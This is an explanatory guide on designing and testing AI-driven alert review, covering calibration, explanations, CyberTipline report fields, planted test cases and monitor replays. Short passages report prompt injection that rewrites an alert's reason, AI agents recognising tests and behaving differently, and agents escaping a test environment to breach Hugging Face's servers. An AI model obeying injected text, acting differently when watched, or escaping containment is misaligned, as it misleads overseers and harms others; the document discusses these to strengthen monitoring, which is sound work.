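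The rules don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those uses include sorting emergency patients and helping to run the electricity supply. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. A sepsis model that counts as a medical device would probably fall into that group. Many other alerting systems, perhaps including the invented company's, may not count as high-risk at all.

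## Giving each alert a confidence score and a reason

Software can group, rank and cap alerts only by information that every alert has in a fixed form. It can't merge two alerts about one account unless both have an account field, and it can't pick the day's ten alerts most likely to be correct unless each has a score. A note that a case "looks quite serious" helps a person but not a sorting program. Designers therefore give each alert a *record*, a set of named fields that always take the same form.

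Some fields in an alert are for the software and others are for the reviewer. The designer has to decide separately which ones to display, because a score that helps rank alerts can mislead a reviewer who sees it.

### A sample alert record

This invented record describes one suspected fraud in the running example:

| Field | Value | Mainly used by |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping key | Account 48213, fraud | Software |
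| Detector version | 4.2 | Software |
| Subject | Account 48213 | Both |
| Time window | 09:12 to 11:40 today | Both |
| Severity | Moderate | Software |
| Confidence | 62% | Software |
| Reason | New device logged in, then added three payees in ten minutes | Reviewer |
| Links to evidence | Login record, payee list, pending transfer | Reviewer |
| What would rule it out | The customer registered the new device from the old one | Reviewer |
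| Suggested action | Hold the transfer and phone the customer | Reviewer |
| Deadline | 12:40, when the transfer clears | Both |
| Merged alerts | 4 | Both |

The detector version matters because a score of 62% from version 4.2 may mean something different from 62% from version 4.1, so the team has to check each version's scores separately. On the morning when a faulty update sent 40 alerts to the high tier, the version field would have shown that they all came from the new version.

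The time window should show when the suspicious events happened, not when the software created the alert. A reviewer who opens the case at noon needs to know which two and a half hours of activity to read.

The line about what would rule out the alert gives the reviewer something to check first. At the supercomputing centre in Illinois, about half of the network alerts had innocent explanations that somebody had to know before closing them. If the rule's author writes the usual innocent explanation into the record, a new reviewer can check it without asking a colleague.

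Software also needs to distinguish a confidence score of zero from a missing score. If an older tool sends alerts without scores and the ranking program reads the blanks as 0%, those alerts go to the bottom of the queue whatever they contain.

### What existing standards include

Several industries have published standard formats for alerts and similar messages. Security teams use STIX to share information about threats between organisations, OCSF to describe alerts from different security tools in one format, and SARIF for results from programs that look for flaws in code. Weather services and emergency agencies use the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) for public warnings. CDS Hooks lets outside software show advice to clinicians inside a health-record system.

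| Standard | Confidence | Severity or priority | Text for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| STIX 2.1 | Optional, 0 to 100 | No field common to all objects | Description |
| OCSF | Low, medium or high for the rule, plus an optional score | Required severity level | Message and description |
| SARIF 2.1.0 | No dedicated field | Note, warning or error, plus an optional rank from 0 to 100 | Required message |
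| CAP 1.2 | Observed, likely, possible, unlikely or unknown | Separate required fields for severity and urgency | Headline, description and instructions |
| CDS Hooks 2.0 | No dedicated field | Info, warning or critical | Required summary of under 140 characters |

CAP, from 2010, is the oldest of these versions and probably the best model for ranking alerts. It requires the sender to state severity, urgency and certainty separately, so a severe but unlikely flood can't look the same as a certain but minor one. The others would benefit from a feature of CDS Hooks that lets the clinician's system report whether the clinician accepted or overrode the advice, and why.

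The standards also define confidence differently. OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025) defines it as the creator's confidence that the data are correct, and treats a missing value as unspecified confidence. In the OCSF-based format that Query's *Security Finding* documents, the low, medium or high rating refers to the accuracy of the rule that raised the alert. Two alerts from one rule therefore get the same rating even if the evidence for one is far stronger, so the software can't use the rating to choose between them. The format also has a separate score, which comes from whichever tool sent the alert, so its meaning varies from tool to tool.

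Converting between scales loses information. EclecticIQ's *STIX 2.1 Common Properties* describes a product that turns the STIX number into a word: 1 to 29 becomes low, 30 to 69 medium, and 70 to 100 high. In the invented example, five of the eight high-tier cases and eight of the 24 medium-tier cases are real, so average confidence should be about 62% in the high tier and 33% in the medium tier. This product would label both averages "medium". John (2016) warned on the STIX committee's mailing list of a worse problem, that a "high" from one tool could become the top grade on a scale where that grade means other sources have confirmed the information, even though nobody has checked.

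A team that adopts a standard should write down what its confidence number means, for example "the chance that a reviewer with full access to the account would call this case harmful", and keep the original number next to any converted label.

### Checking whether the scores are right

A confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches how often alerts with that score turn out to be real. Of 100 alerts with a score of 30%, about 30 should be real.

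The quickest way to check the confidence scores is to compare their average with the share of cases that are real. At the stricter threshold, the invented team gets 161 cases a day and 21 of them are real, so the average score should be about 13%. An average of 50% would imply about 80 real cases a day.

Passing this check isn't enough, because scores that are too high for some cases and too low for others can still average 13%. The team should also sort the cases into bands by score and compare each band with what reviewers found. One day has too few cases for this, so the table below pools 20 invented working days, with 3,220 cases, 420 of them real:

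| Stated confidence | Cases | Average stated confidence | Real cases found | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 2,500 | 10% | 125 | 5% |
| 20% to 50% | 400 | 35% | 100 | 25% |
| 50% to 80% | 200 | 65% | 105 | 53% |
| Over 80% | 120 | 90% | 90 | 75% |

This detector is overconfident in every band. Its average score is 19.5%, but only 13% of cases are real. Its *expected calibration error*, the average gap across bands weighted by the number of cases in each, is 6.5 percentage points. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap even in the top band, where 90 of 120 cases were real. The true share there probably lies between about 67% and 83%, below the stated 90%.

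A simple fix is for the software to replace each raw score with the share of cases at that level that reviewers found to be real. If reviewers confirmed 75% of the cases scored at 90%, for example, the 90% becomes 75%. Smoother methods, such as fitting a curve through the points, work on the same principle. As long as the corrected scores rise with the raw ones, the cases stay in the same order.

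Calibration doesn't measure whether the detector can tell cases apart. If 13% of cases were real problems, a detector that gave every case a score of 13% would be perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking. A team needs both calibration and a good AUROC, which measures how well the detector ranks cases.

Calibration also goes out of date. If harmful sessions became twice as common and the detector behaved the same, the odds that any given case was harmful would double, and a case that should have scored 13% before should now score about 23%. The scores may also be accurate for fraud but not for threats, so each type of harm needs its own check when there are enough cases.

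Finally, the check relies on the reviewers' decisions. If they can see a score of 90%, they may uphold more of those cases because of it, and the detector will then look better calibrated than it is. A second reviewer should therefore judge a sample of cases with the scores hidden.

### Multiplying confidence by severity

With calibrated scores, the software can rank cases by expected harm, which is the chance that the alert is real multiplied by the harm if it is. The severity number has to reflect how much worse one harm is than another. Suppose the invented company decides that a violent threat is ten times as bad as a fraud, and a fraud ten times as bad as a spam account:

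| Case | Confidence | Harm if real | Expected harm | Result if severity is only 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threat | 20% | 100 | 20 | 0.6 |
| Fraud | 90% | 10 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Spam account | 95% | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The violent threat ranks first when the severity numbers reflect how harmful the company thinks each case is. If the company just numbers its severity labels from one to three, the threat falls behind the spam account. Many tools multiply labels this way, and the resulting scores are close to meaningless because "high" severity is usually much more than three times as bad as "low".

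Calibration errors can also change the order. If threats scored 20% were real only 5% of the time, their expected harm would be 5 and the fraud should come first. Expected harm also leaves out how fast the harm grows and how long a review takes, and the tier rules cover both.

### How well language models state their confidence

Some alerts now come from language models, which can state a confidence percentage when asked. Early evidence suggested that these percentages were unreliable. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that the models they tested mostly gave multiples of five between 80% and 100%, however hard the question was. Such scores would be useless in the invented queue, where most cases deserve less than 20%, and would leave many alerts tied.

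*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) asked leading models to state their confidence in each answer to a set of very hard academic questions. The models in the first release answered fewer than one in ten correctly, and their calibration errors were above 70 percentage points. The exam kept only questions that earlier models had got wrong, which makes overconfidence look worse than it would on ordinary work.

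The evidence closest to alert review comes from *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025), which tested three models on 350 security threat reports. The models were overconfident and gave different answers to the same question on different runs. Showing them a few worked examples and training them further on the task helped only partly.

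Part of the cause may be how developers test and train the models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can only raise a model's score, so models learn to guess.

Developers have replaced most of the models in these studies, and newer ones may do better. A team can check by testing the model it uses on its own cases. Instead of asking the model for a percentage, the team can also run it ten times on the same case and count how often it classifies the case as harmful. This count is a raw score that the team can correct with the table of bands. Eight out of ten doesn't mean an 80% chance of harm, because the model can make the same mistake every time.

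### What a confidence score does to the reviewer

Whether to show reviewers the score is a separate question. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), people predicted, with a model's help, whether someone had a high income. Participants who saw the model's confidence followed its predictions more when confidence was high and less when it was low, as a designer would want, but their decisions were no more accurate. They probably knew little that the model didn't, so they had no better answer when its confidence was low.

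Reviewers of AI alerts often know more than the detector. They can read the whole account history or phone the customer, so a low score could usefully prompt them to look further. But they may rely on the score instead of looking. A case scored at 5% is easy to close without reading, and 125 of the real cases in the 20-day table are in the lowest band.

### Explanations make people agree more

A written reason may not help reviewers spot the AI's mistakes, though many designers expect it to. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people an AI helper about as accurate as they were and asked them to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive and to answer law-school admission questions. People and AI together did better than either alone. Adding explanations didn't improve the result further, because they made people more likely to accept the AI's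 answer whether it was right or wrong.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) found much the same among 457 hospital clinicians diagnosing patients with acute breathing failure. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A deliberately biased model, which for example always diagnosed pneumonia in patients over 80, cut their accuracy by 11 percentage points. Highlighting the parts of the X-ray that the model had used should have exposed the bias, but accuracy still fell by 9 points.

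Language models write much more fluent reasons than those earlier systems did, and studies from 2025 suggest that the problem remains:

- Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested 308 people who answered questions with a model's help. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.
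- Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length didn't make it more accurate.
- Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases, and half of the doctors saw a model's advice that contained deliberate errors in three of them. Those doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for doctors whose advice had no planted errors. All of them had already completed training in the use of AI.

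Security analysts may react in the same way. For *Too Much to Trust?* (2025), Rastogi, Pant and colleagues surveyed 248 people and held 24 interviews. Security staff said they would accept less accurate AI output if the explanation seemed relevant and cited evidence. The study did not measure how they reviewed real alerts.

The damage persuasive reasons can do depends on how often the alerts are right. In the invented example, 140 of the 161 daily cases are false. If persuasive reasons led reviewers to uphold an extra 5% of cases, whether or not the cases were real, they would catch about one more real case a day and act against about seven more innocent users. If nine in ten alerts were real, the same reasons would mostly do good.

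### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

The most useful study for someone designing an alert screen is probably *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind. People checked whether statements written by an AI were true, with help from another AI. When the helper showed its verdict, its confidence and an explanation, people relied on it too much. When it showed only search results and evidence, they trusted it more appropriately. Using the confidence score to decide which ratings to take from the AI and which from people gave better results than using either alone.

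This fits the findings of a study by Singh and colleagues, cited by Conklin and colleagues, of analysts who used a language model for months in a working security centre. The analysts mostly asked it to help them understand what they were looking at, such as an unfamiliar command, and seldom asked it for a final decision. Singh and colleagues advise giving analysts evidence instead of recommendations.

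In the invented record, the reason should therefore describe what happened (a new device, three payees, ten minutes) without adding "this is almost certainly fraud". Each fact should link to the log entry behind it. Software can check these links before the alert goes out by confirming that the login record exists and lists a new device. An alert whose links fail the check should still go to a reviewer, but without the reason.

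These checks matter because a language model's explanation may be wrong about why it flagged the case. Conklin and colleagues note that written reasoning often doesn't reflect the computation that produced the answer. Alerts from a simple rule don't have this problem, because the rule itself is why the alert was raised. It is safer to treat a model's explanation as a list of things to look at.

An attacker may also be able to influence the text by writing messages or file names that the model reads. These can contain instructions such as "describe this activity as routine maintenance", which is known as *prompt injection*. Ndichu and colleagues recommend testing for this in any security tool that uses a language model, and measuring how often the tool makes things up and how much investigation time it saves.

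Listing what would rule an alert out gives reviewers the case against it, and the evidence that this helps is mixed. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024), Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 people check factual claims. Those who read a model's explanation were faster than those who used a search engine and about as accurate, but they were badly misled when the explanation was wrong. Showing them arguments for and against the claim reduced this problem but didn't make them more accurate than people using the search engine. A specific fact to check is probably better than an argument, though nobody seems to have tested that on alerts.

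### Having the reviewer decide first

Another way to stop reviewers from relying too much on the AI is to hide its view until they have formed their own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested versions of this with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think*. Some participants had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to ask for it, and some had to wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

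Deciding first can also make people too stubborn. For *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read animal X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. They didn't take longer to do the task.

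*From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, found that it made little difference whether clinicians saw a language model's opinion before or after giving their own. They scored 85% on diagnostic cases when they saw it before, 82% when they saw it after, and 75% without the model. The model was better than the unaided clinicians in this test, so agreeing with it usually helped. The result may not apply to a detector whose alerts are 87% false.

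For alert review, the order can only be partly reversed, because every case in the queue has already been flagged. The screen can still hide the score, tier and suggested action until the reviewer has looked at the evidence and recorded a first judgement. Doing this for every spam account would waste reviewers' patience. It makes most sense before decisions that are hard to undo, such as reporting a user to the police, and on a small random sample of other cases, which also provides the unbiased decisions needed for the calibration check.

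### The cost in reading time

Longer alerts take reviewers more time to read. At 240 words a minute, a 200-word reason takes 50 seconds. Over 161 cases a day, that adds up to about two and a quarter hours, which would raise the invented team's utilisation from 75% to 81%, just over the 80% ceiling. A 25-word reason would take about 17 minutes a day.

A reason is worth including only if it saves more time than it takes. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues measured this with working content moderators in *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024). Moderators often ignored generic explanations, which didn't change their speed. Structured explanations, which marked the parts of a post that broke the policy, cut decision time by 7.4%. The same cut on ten-minute reviews would save the invented team about two hours a day, but it might not carry over, because moderators judge single posts much faster than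 that.

Conklin and colleagues suggest adjusting the length of each alert's explanation to the reviewer's workload. Their proposed system would show a busy reviewer only the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning, and every step when the workload is light. A simpler version for most teams is to display one line and let the reviewer open the rest.

### Missing fields in child-abuse reports

Reports to the CyberTipline, the American system for reporting child sexual exploitation online, can lack the fields that people need. Federal law requires online platforms to report child sexual abuse material that they become aware of. The reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that tries to locate the offender and victim and passes the reports to the police. Platforms largely decide how much information to include.

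*How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, an April 2024 study by the Stanford Internet Observatory, draws on interviews with 66 people from technology companies, police forces and child-safety groups. It concludes that although police were receiving far more reports than they could investigate, volume wasn't the main problem. An officer might have two reports, each about a person who had uploaded one illegal image. One would lead nowhere and the other would uncover ongoing abuse of a child, but the officer couldn't tell from the reports which to investigate first.

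The interviews suggested that reports were more useful when they included details about the offender, particularly the internet address used for the upload, along with details about the victim, the file or chat itself, and the time of the incident. Two small checkboxes also made a large difference:

- One indicates whether somebody at the company viewed the file. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that police need a warrant to open a reported file that nobody at the platform has viewed. If the box is empty, officers may need a warrant and NCMEC can't look at the file to help them.
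- The other marks a possible meme, an illegal image that many people share out of outrage or as a bad joke. Without it, officers have to work through large numbers of reports that lead nowhere.

Platforms left fields empty because executives didn't assign engineers to fill them in and because experienced staff left without writing down what they knew. NCMEC was also reluctant to give written advice, since a 2016 court ruling treats it as part of the government, and if the government tells a company what to search for, a court may throw out the evidence. Software can also make it easy to file reports with little detail. According to ROOST, whose open-source tool Coop helps platforms file these reports, a company needs only a few settings to start, and the reports contain minimal information about the user unless the company sets up an optional connection to its user data.

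### What changed after 2024

The REPORT Act, passed in 2024, fixed some of this. It extended the time that platforms must keep reported material from 90 days to a year, according to *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Pfefferkorn, 2024). Pfefferkorn, who co-wrote the Stanford study, adds that an industry group published a free guide to filing reports. NCMEC has since issued non-binding written guidelines.

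The share of reports with too little information to act on nevertheless grew. NCMEC couldn't tell which police force should get about 4% of reports from 2021 to 2023 and over 8% of industry reports in 2024, according to Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly*. In 2025, the share was more than 10% of 21.2 million industry reports, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

A few companies account for much of the problem. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) gives NCMEC figures for eight of them. Grindr, a dating app, included some location information in 35% of its reports in 2024 but only 4% in 2025, and omitted it even from reports it had marked high priority. More than 90% of the reports from X.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, were originally unusable because they contained so little about the user,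 but the company later resent them with the missing details.

Amazon's AI division sent the largest batch, about 1.1 million reports, or 5% of the industry total. None gave police anything to act on. They came from automatic scans of public web data that Amazon was collecting to train its models. When people at Amazon later reviewed the 1,098,047 flagged items, they found that only 4,376 were real (Amazon (2026)), and Amazon withdrew the rest. The scans therefore had a predictive value of 0.4%, compared with 13% for the cases that reach the invented team.

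The form made the confusion worse. It had a single checkbox for "Generative AI", and Amazon ticked it because the images came from AI training data. Readers of the published totals thought it meant that AI had made the images. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports with the box ticked in the first half of 2025, and that none of Amazon's involved AI-generated material. For about six months, journalists and members of Congress cited the total as evidence of a flood of AI-made abuse images.

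Amazon had deliberately set a low matching threshold to avoid missing anything. Its reports included neither the file nor its digital fingerprint, and NCMEC learned about the false positives only in January 2026. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes Amazon's defence that it told NCMEC in 2024 that the reports wouldn't be actionable and used a separate channel to keep them apart from its others. That seems a fair point about the missing user details, which Amazon didn't have, but it doesn't explain why the reports left out the threshold or any measure of confidence, which Amazon could have supplied. Two more fields, for detection method and confidence, would have let NCMEC set the whole batch aside within days.

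NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had begun rebuilding the reporting system, which will take several years and allow more detailed reports, but that the quality of the reports will always be limited by what companies choose to enter.

Pressure on the companies seems to have worked faster. In August 2026, NCMEC wrote that all eight had significantly improved their reports since the Senate inquiry opened in April, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Amazon now has people check matches from the public web before it reports them, and its reports include the file and its web address. Snapchat added labels for sextortion and for contact between minors. Grindr resubmitted about 7,000 old reports with location data and promised to do the same for 54,000 more.

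The committee may give the inquiry too much credit, since NCMEC's annual report dates the improvements at Amazon, Grindr and X.AI to the early months of 2026. The August update also gives no new figures for the share of reports with a usable location, so it isn't yet clear how much easier it has become for police to choose which report to open first.

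## Testing whether reviewers still catch what matters

The hypothetical team reads 161 cases a day instead of facing 1,040 alerts. The workload is now manageable, but the team still doesn't know how much harm it catches, and the figures most teams already collect don't measure this well.

### Why the usual figures mislead

Teams usually track how many alerts arrive, how quickly reviewers close them, and how many they override. Suppose the invented company raises its threshold again, from the setting that catches 60% of harmful sessions to the one that catches 40%, and that reviewers judge every case correctly:

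| | 60% setting | 40% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a day | 161 | 37 |
| Share of reviewers' time used | 75% | 17% |
| Share of cases dismissed | 87% | 62% |
| Predictive value | 13% | 38% |
| Real incidents missed, out of 35 | 14 | 21 |

A manager would see the top four figures improve. The number of missed incidents rises by half, but ordinary dashboards don't show it because nobody opens a case for an incident that raised no alert.

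Override rates are hard to interpret even when the threshold stays the same. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, notes that an override may mean the message was a duplicate, the clinician knew of an exception, or the decision was clinically justified. Clinicians may also override an alert because it is broken. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to check newly admitted patients' home medicines that also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record.

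An average also hides differences between types of alert. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that clinicians in two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of about 4.4 million medication alerts. The researchers judged a sample of 307 alerts and found that clinicians most often went wrong on drug allergies. A hospital could lower the 95% by removing duplicate alerts without fixing the allergy problem.

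Acceptance can also be misleading. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many physicians who changed an order after an alert later re-entered the original. The study therefore counted an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override.

### Better measures

The most important figure is the share of real incidents that the detector and the reviewers catch together:

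team catch rate = share of real incidents that the detector flags × share of those that reviewers uphold

At the 60% setting, the invented detector flags 21 of the 35 daily incidents. If reviewers uphold 85% of the real cases they see, the team catches about 18, or 51%. The detector didn't flag 14 of the 17 missed incidents, so even perfect reviewers would catch only three more.

The *share of justified overrides* shows how often reviewers were right to dismiss an alert. To measure it, someone has to judge a sample of dismissals again with access to the full record. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* did this for 300 warnings about drugs that can harm the kidneys, 200 of them from the doctors who overrode most often. A researcher and then a senior physician judged each override against written criteria, and a third person settled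 disagreements. The judges didn't know how often any particular doctor overrode alerts.

In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged that 158 of 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts in primary care (32%) were inappropriate. The systematic review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reports a study that found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

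When most alerts are false, though, reviewers can easily achieve a high share of justified overrides. The reviewers in the invented example dismiss 143 cases a day and are right about 140 of them, or 98%. The three they wrongly dismiss are one in seven of the real cases that reached them. A team should therefore report how many real cases it dismissed as well as the percentage of dismissals that were right.

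*Time to act on real cases* needs its own figure because false cases close quickly and pull down the overall average. If the invented team closed its 140 false cases in five minutes each but took three hours over each of the 21 real ones, the average would be only 28 minutes. The clock should start when the harmful event begins, since an alert may come hours later. Real cases that reviewers wrongly dismissed should count as still waiting, or the team could improve its time by missing the hard ones.

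The team should track the age of the oldest unread alert in every tier, because the average time to open an alert includes only alerts someone has opened. A team that always takes the newest alert first can have a short average wait even if an alert from three weeks ago is still unread.

*Agreement between two independent reviewers* shows whether the decision depends on who happens to open the case. Simple agreement looks too good when most cases are false, since two people who dismiss nearly everything will agree nearly all the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

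kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two reviewers judge the same 161 cases. Each upholds 20, and they have 15 of those in common. They agree on 151 cases, or 94%. Two people who each upheld 20 cases at random would agree on about 78%, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.78) ÷ (1 − 0.78), or about 0.7. The judges in the kidney-drug study reached a kappa of 0.93.

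High agreement between reviewers doesn't prove that they are right. As in the calibration check, the second reviewer should judge with the score hidden, and shouldn't see the first reviewer's decision either.

### Planting cases with known answers

The most direct way to test reviewers is to put cases with known answers into their queue. Airports do this with *threat image projection*, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scan of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they see something suspicious and learn at once whether it was a test. If it was, they inspect the bag again without the added image.

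Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of these tests at a European airport, covering 728 screeners and about 1.2 million planted images, which appeared in 2.9% of bags. They checked the scores against the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

Screeners' scores on the planted images predicted who would find the real items in the covert tests. Screeners found 79% of those items. The odds of finding one were nearly 50% higher for a screener whose planted-image score was one standard deviation above average, which would raise a 79% chance to roughly 85%. But screeners scored higher on the planted images than on the covert tests, so a planted-image score of 90% doesn't mean that a screener would find 90% of real bombs.

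Comparing individuals fairly also takes many planted images. Buser and colleagues split each screener's images into two random groups and checked whether the same people did well on both. With about 100 images per person, roughly 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners, and the rest was chance. That is enough for a rough comparison of groups, but the usual minimum for decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for retraining, is 80%. Reaching 80% took 159 images per person in the first half-year and 324 in the last.

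The number rose because the test was getting too easy. As the average score climbed past 90%, scores bunched near the top and the images no longer separated good screeners from very good ones. By the last half-year, 82% of screeners had seen too few images to reach the 80% standard. The researchers couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had simply come to recognise the images. They advise replacing the easiest images when the average nears 90%.

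Airports also hope that planted images will counter the low-prevalence effect, people's tendency to miss what they rarely find, and that the feedback will keep screeners motivated. Buser and colleagues tested the images only as a measure of performance, so their study can't show whether planting them improves the detection of real threats. They also had no usable figures for false alarms, and without those, a screener who called every bag suspicious would score 100%.

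The invented company could plant five cases a day, about 3% of the queue, as the airport did. Each reviewer would see 100 in about four months, and the team as a whole would see 100 in 20 days. The most realistic cases are copies of past incidents with the names and details changed. The software has to keep decisions on planted cases from having real consequences, such as freezing an account or calling the police, and it should reveal the test only after the reviewer has decided. The company should also plant some harmless cases that look suspicious, to catch reviewers who uphold every alert.

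Planted cases can lead reviewers to dismiss real ones. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only in tests may assume a bag is safe once the software reports that it contains no test image. A reviewer who upholds a case and learns that it wasn't planted should therefore treat it as real until someone has checked.

When reviewers monitor an AI agent, the agent may also notice that it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains that test environments that looked realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. In one comparison, models that reasoned a lot about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. The test scores still helped to rank the models, much as the planted images helped to rank the screeners, but they were unreliable estimates of behaviour in real use.

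### Sampling the alerts that nobody sees

Planted cases test the reviewers, but testing the threshold requires someone to read a random sample of what it kept out of the queue. OpenAI's 5% sample is a version of this. According to Diario TI, OpenAI takes the sample because it is still working out whether its first screening stage detects unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

The invented team can review 172 cases a day and receives 161, which leaves 11 reviews a day for sampling. The stricter threshold holds back 567 cases a day, seven of them real. If the team reviews a random 11 of these each day, the sample will include a real case about once a week, so the team should find about four in 30 days.

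Four finds give only a rough estimate of the number of missed incidents, which could be anywhere from about two to 18 a day. After a year of sampling, with about 50 finds, the range would narrow to between five and nine.

Suppose instead that the team reads 330 suppressed cases in 30 days and finds nothing. If a share p of the suppressed cases were real, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)^330, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ 330, or 0.9%. Statisticians call this shortcut the *rule of three*: after n cases with no finds, the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n with 95% confidence. The team could therefore find nothing all month and still be missing about five real incidents a day, which is 0.9% of the 567 cases suppressed daily.

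The team can find more real cases with the same 11 reviews a day by sampling more heavily where they are likely. Suppose the 100 cases just below the threshold contain four of the seven real ones. If the team reviews six of those 100 each day and five of the other 467, it should find about eight real cases a month instead of four. To estimate the total, it then has to count each real case found near the threshold as about 17 and each one found further down as about 93. It should keep sampling the lower group, because a new kind of harm might score low.

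Reviewers should not know which cases come from the sample, because they would expect nearly all of those to be false and might skim them. Reviewers can also miss real cases in a mixed queue, so a second person should reread some of the cases they dismiss.

The different kinds of test also have to share the same limited review time. If five of the 11 spare reviews go to planted cases, only six remain for suppressed ones, and a simple random sample would find about two real cases a month. A team that also wants second opinions has to give up some ordinary review or hire another reviewer.

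None of this can reveal incidents that the detector never flagged. Even at the looser setting, only ten of the roughly 98,960 unflagged sessions a day are harmful, so reading 11 unflagged sessions a day at random would turn up a harmful one about every two and a half years.

To find cases the detector missed, the team needs another source, such as complaints from victims, police enquiries or a second detector that works differently. If customers report 20 frauds in a month and the detector had flagged 12 of them, its hit rate for fraud is probably near 60%. That estimate depends on people noticing and reporting the harm. People notice when money disappears, but they may never learn that somebody used an account to plan an attack.

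### Replaying past incidents

A team can also test its current system on records of a past incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, the company replayed their recorded behaviour through its strengthened monitors. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached the servers, NDTV Profit reports.

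Replaying a past incident takes little effort and uses real behaviour, which planted cases may imitate badly. But it is weak evidence about the next incident, because the developers already knew what had happened when they improved the monitors. One remedy is to withhold several old incidents from the people who tune the system and replay only those.

A monitor that flagged everything would also pass a replay of a past incident, so the team should run the replay on the harmless activity from the same days too and count how many other alerts reviewers would have received. An alert that arrives 30 hours early helps little if it is 600th in the queue. To test the reviewers as well, the team can put the replayed alert into a normal day's queue and see whether a reviewer who doesn't know about the incident acts on it.

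OpenAI also tests its monitors on simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Monitors built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more cases than those built on two related models, but Diario TI reports that part of the advantage came from OpenAI tuning the monitoring instructions for Sol. Anyone comparing two alert designs should tune both equally.

### Comparing two designs fairly

A before-and-after comparison is the easiest way to judge a new design, but flu season, new staff or a different mix of patients can also change the results. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts. Only 12 of the 56 non-randomised studies accounted for the time of year. Fifty of the 56 (89%) reported better prescribing, compared with eight of the 13 randomised trials (62%), so the non-randomised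 studies probably overstate the benefit of alerts.

It is safer to randomise reviewers, shifts or hospital wards than individual alerts. If the same reviewer handles alerts from both designs, fatigue from the noisy design would also affect how they handle alerts from the quiet one.

A *stepped-wedge* trial does this by starting every group on the old system and switching groups to the new one at different times, in random order. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* describes such a trial on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. For the first two months, the software recorded sepsis alerts on every ward but hid them from staff. Every two months after that, five more wards began to see theirs. The hidden alerts identify comparable patients on wards where nobody received a warning, and every ward eventually gets the system. Because more wards use the new system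 as time passes, the analysis has to separate its effect from any general trend.

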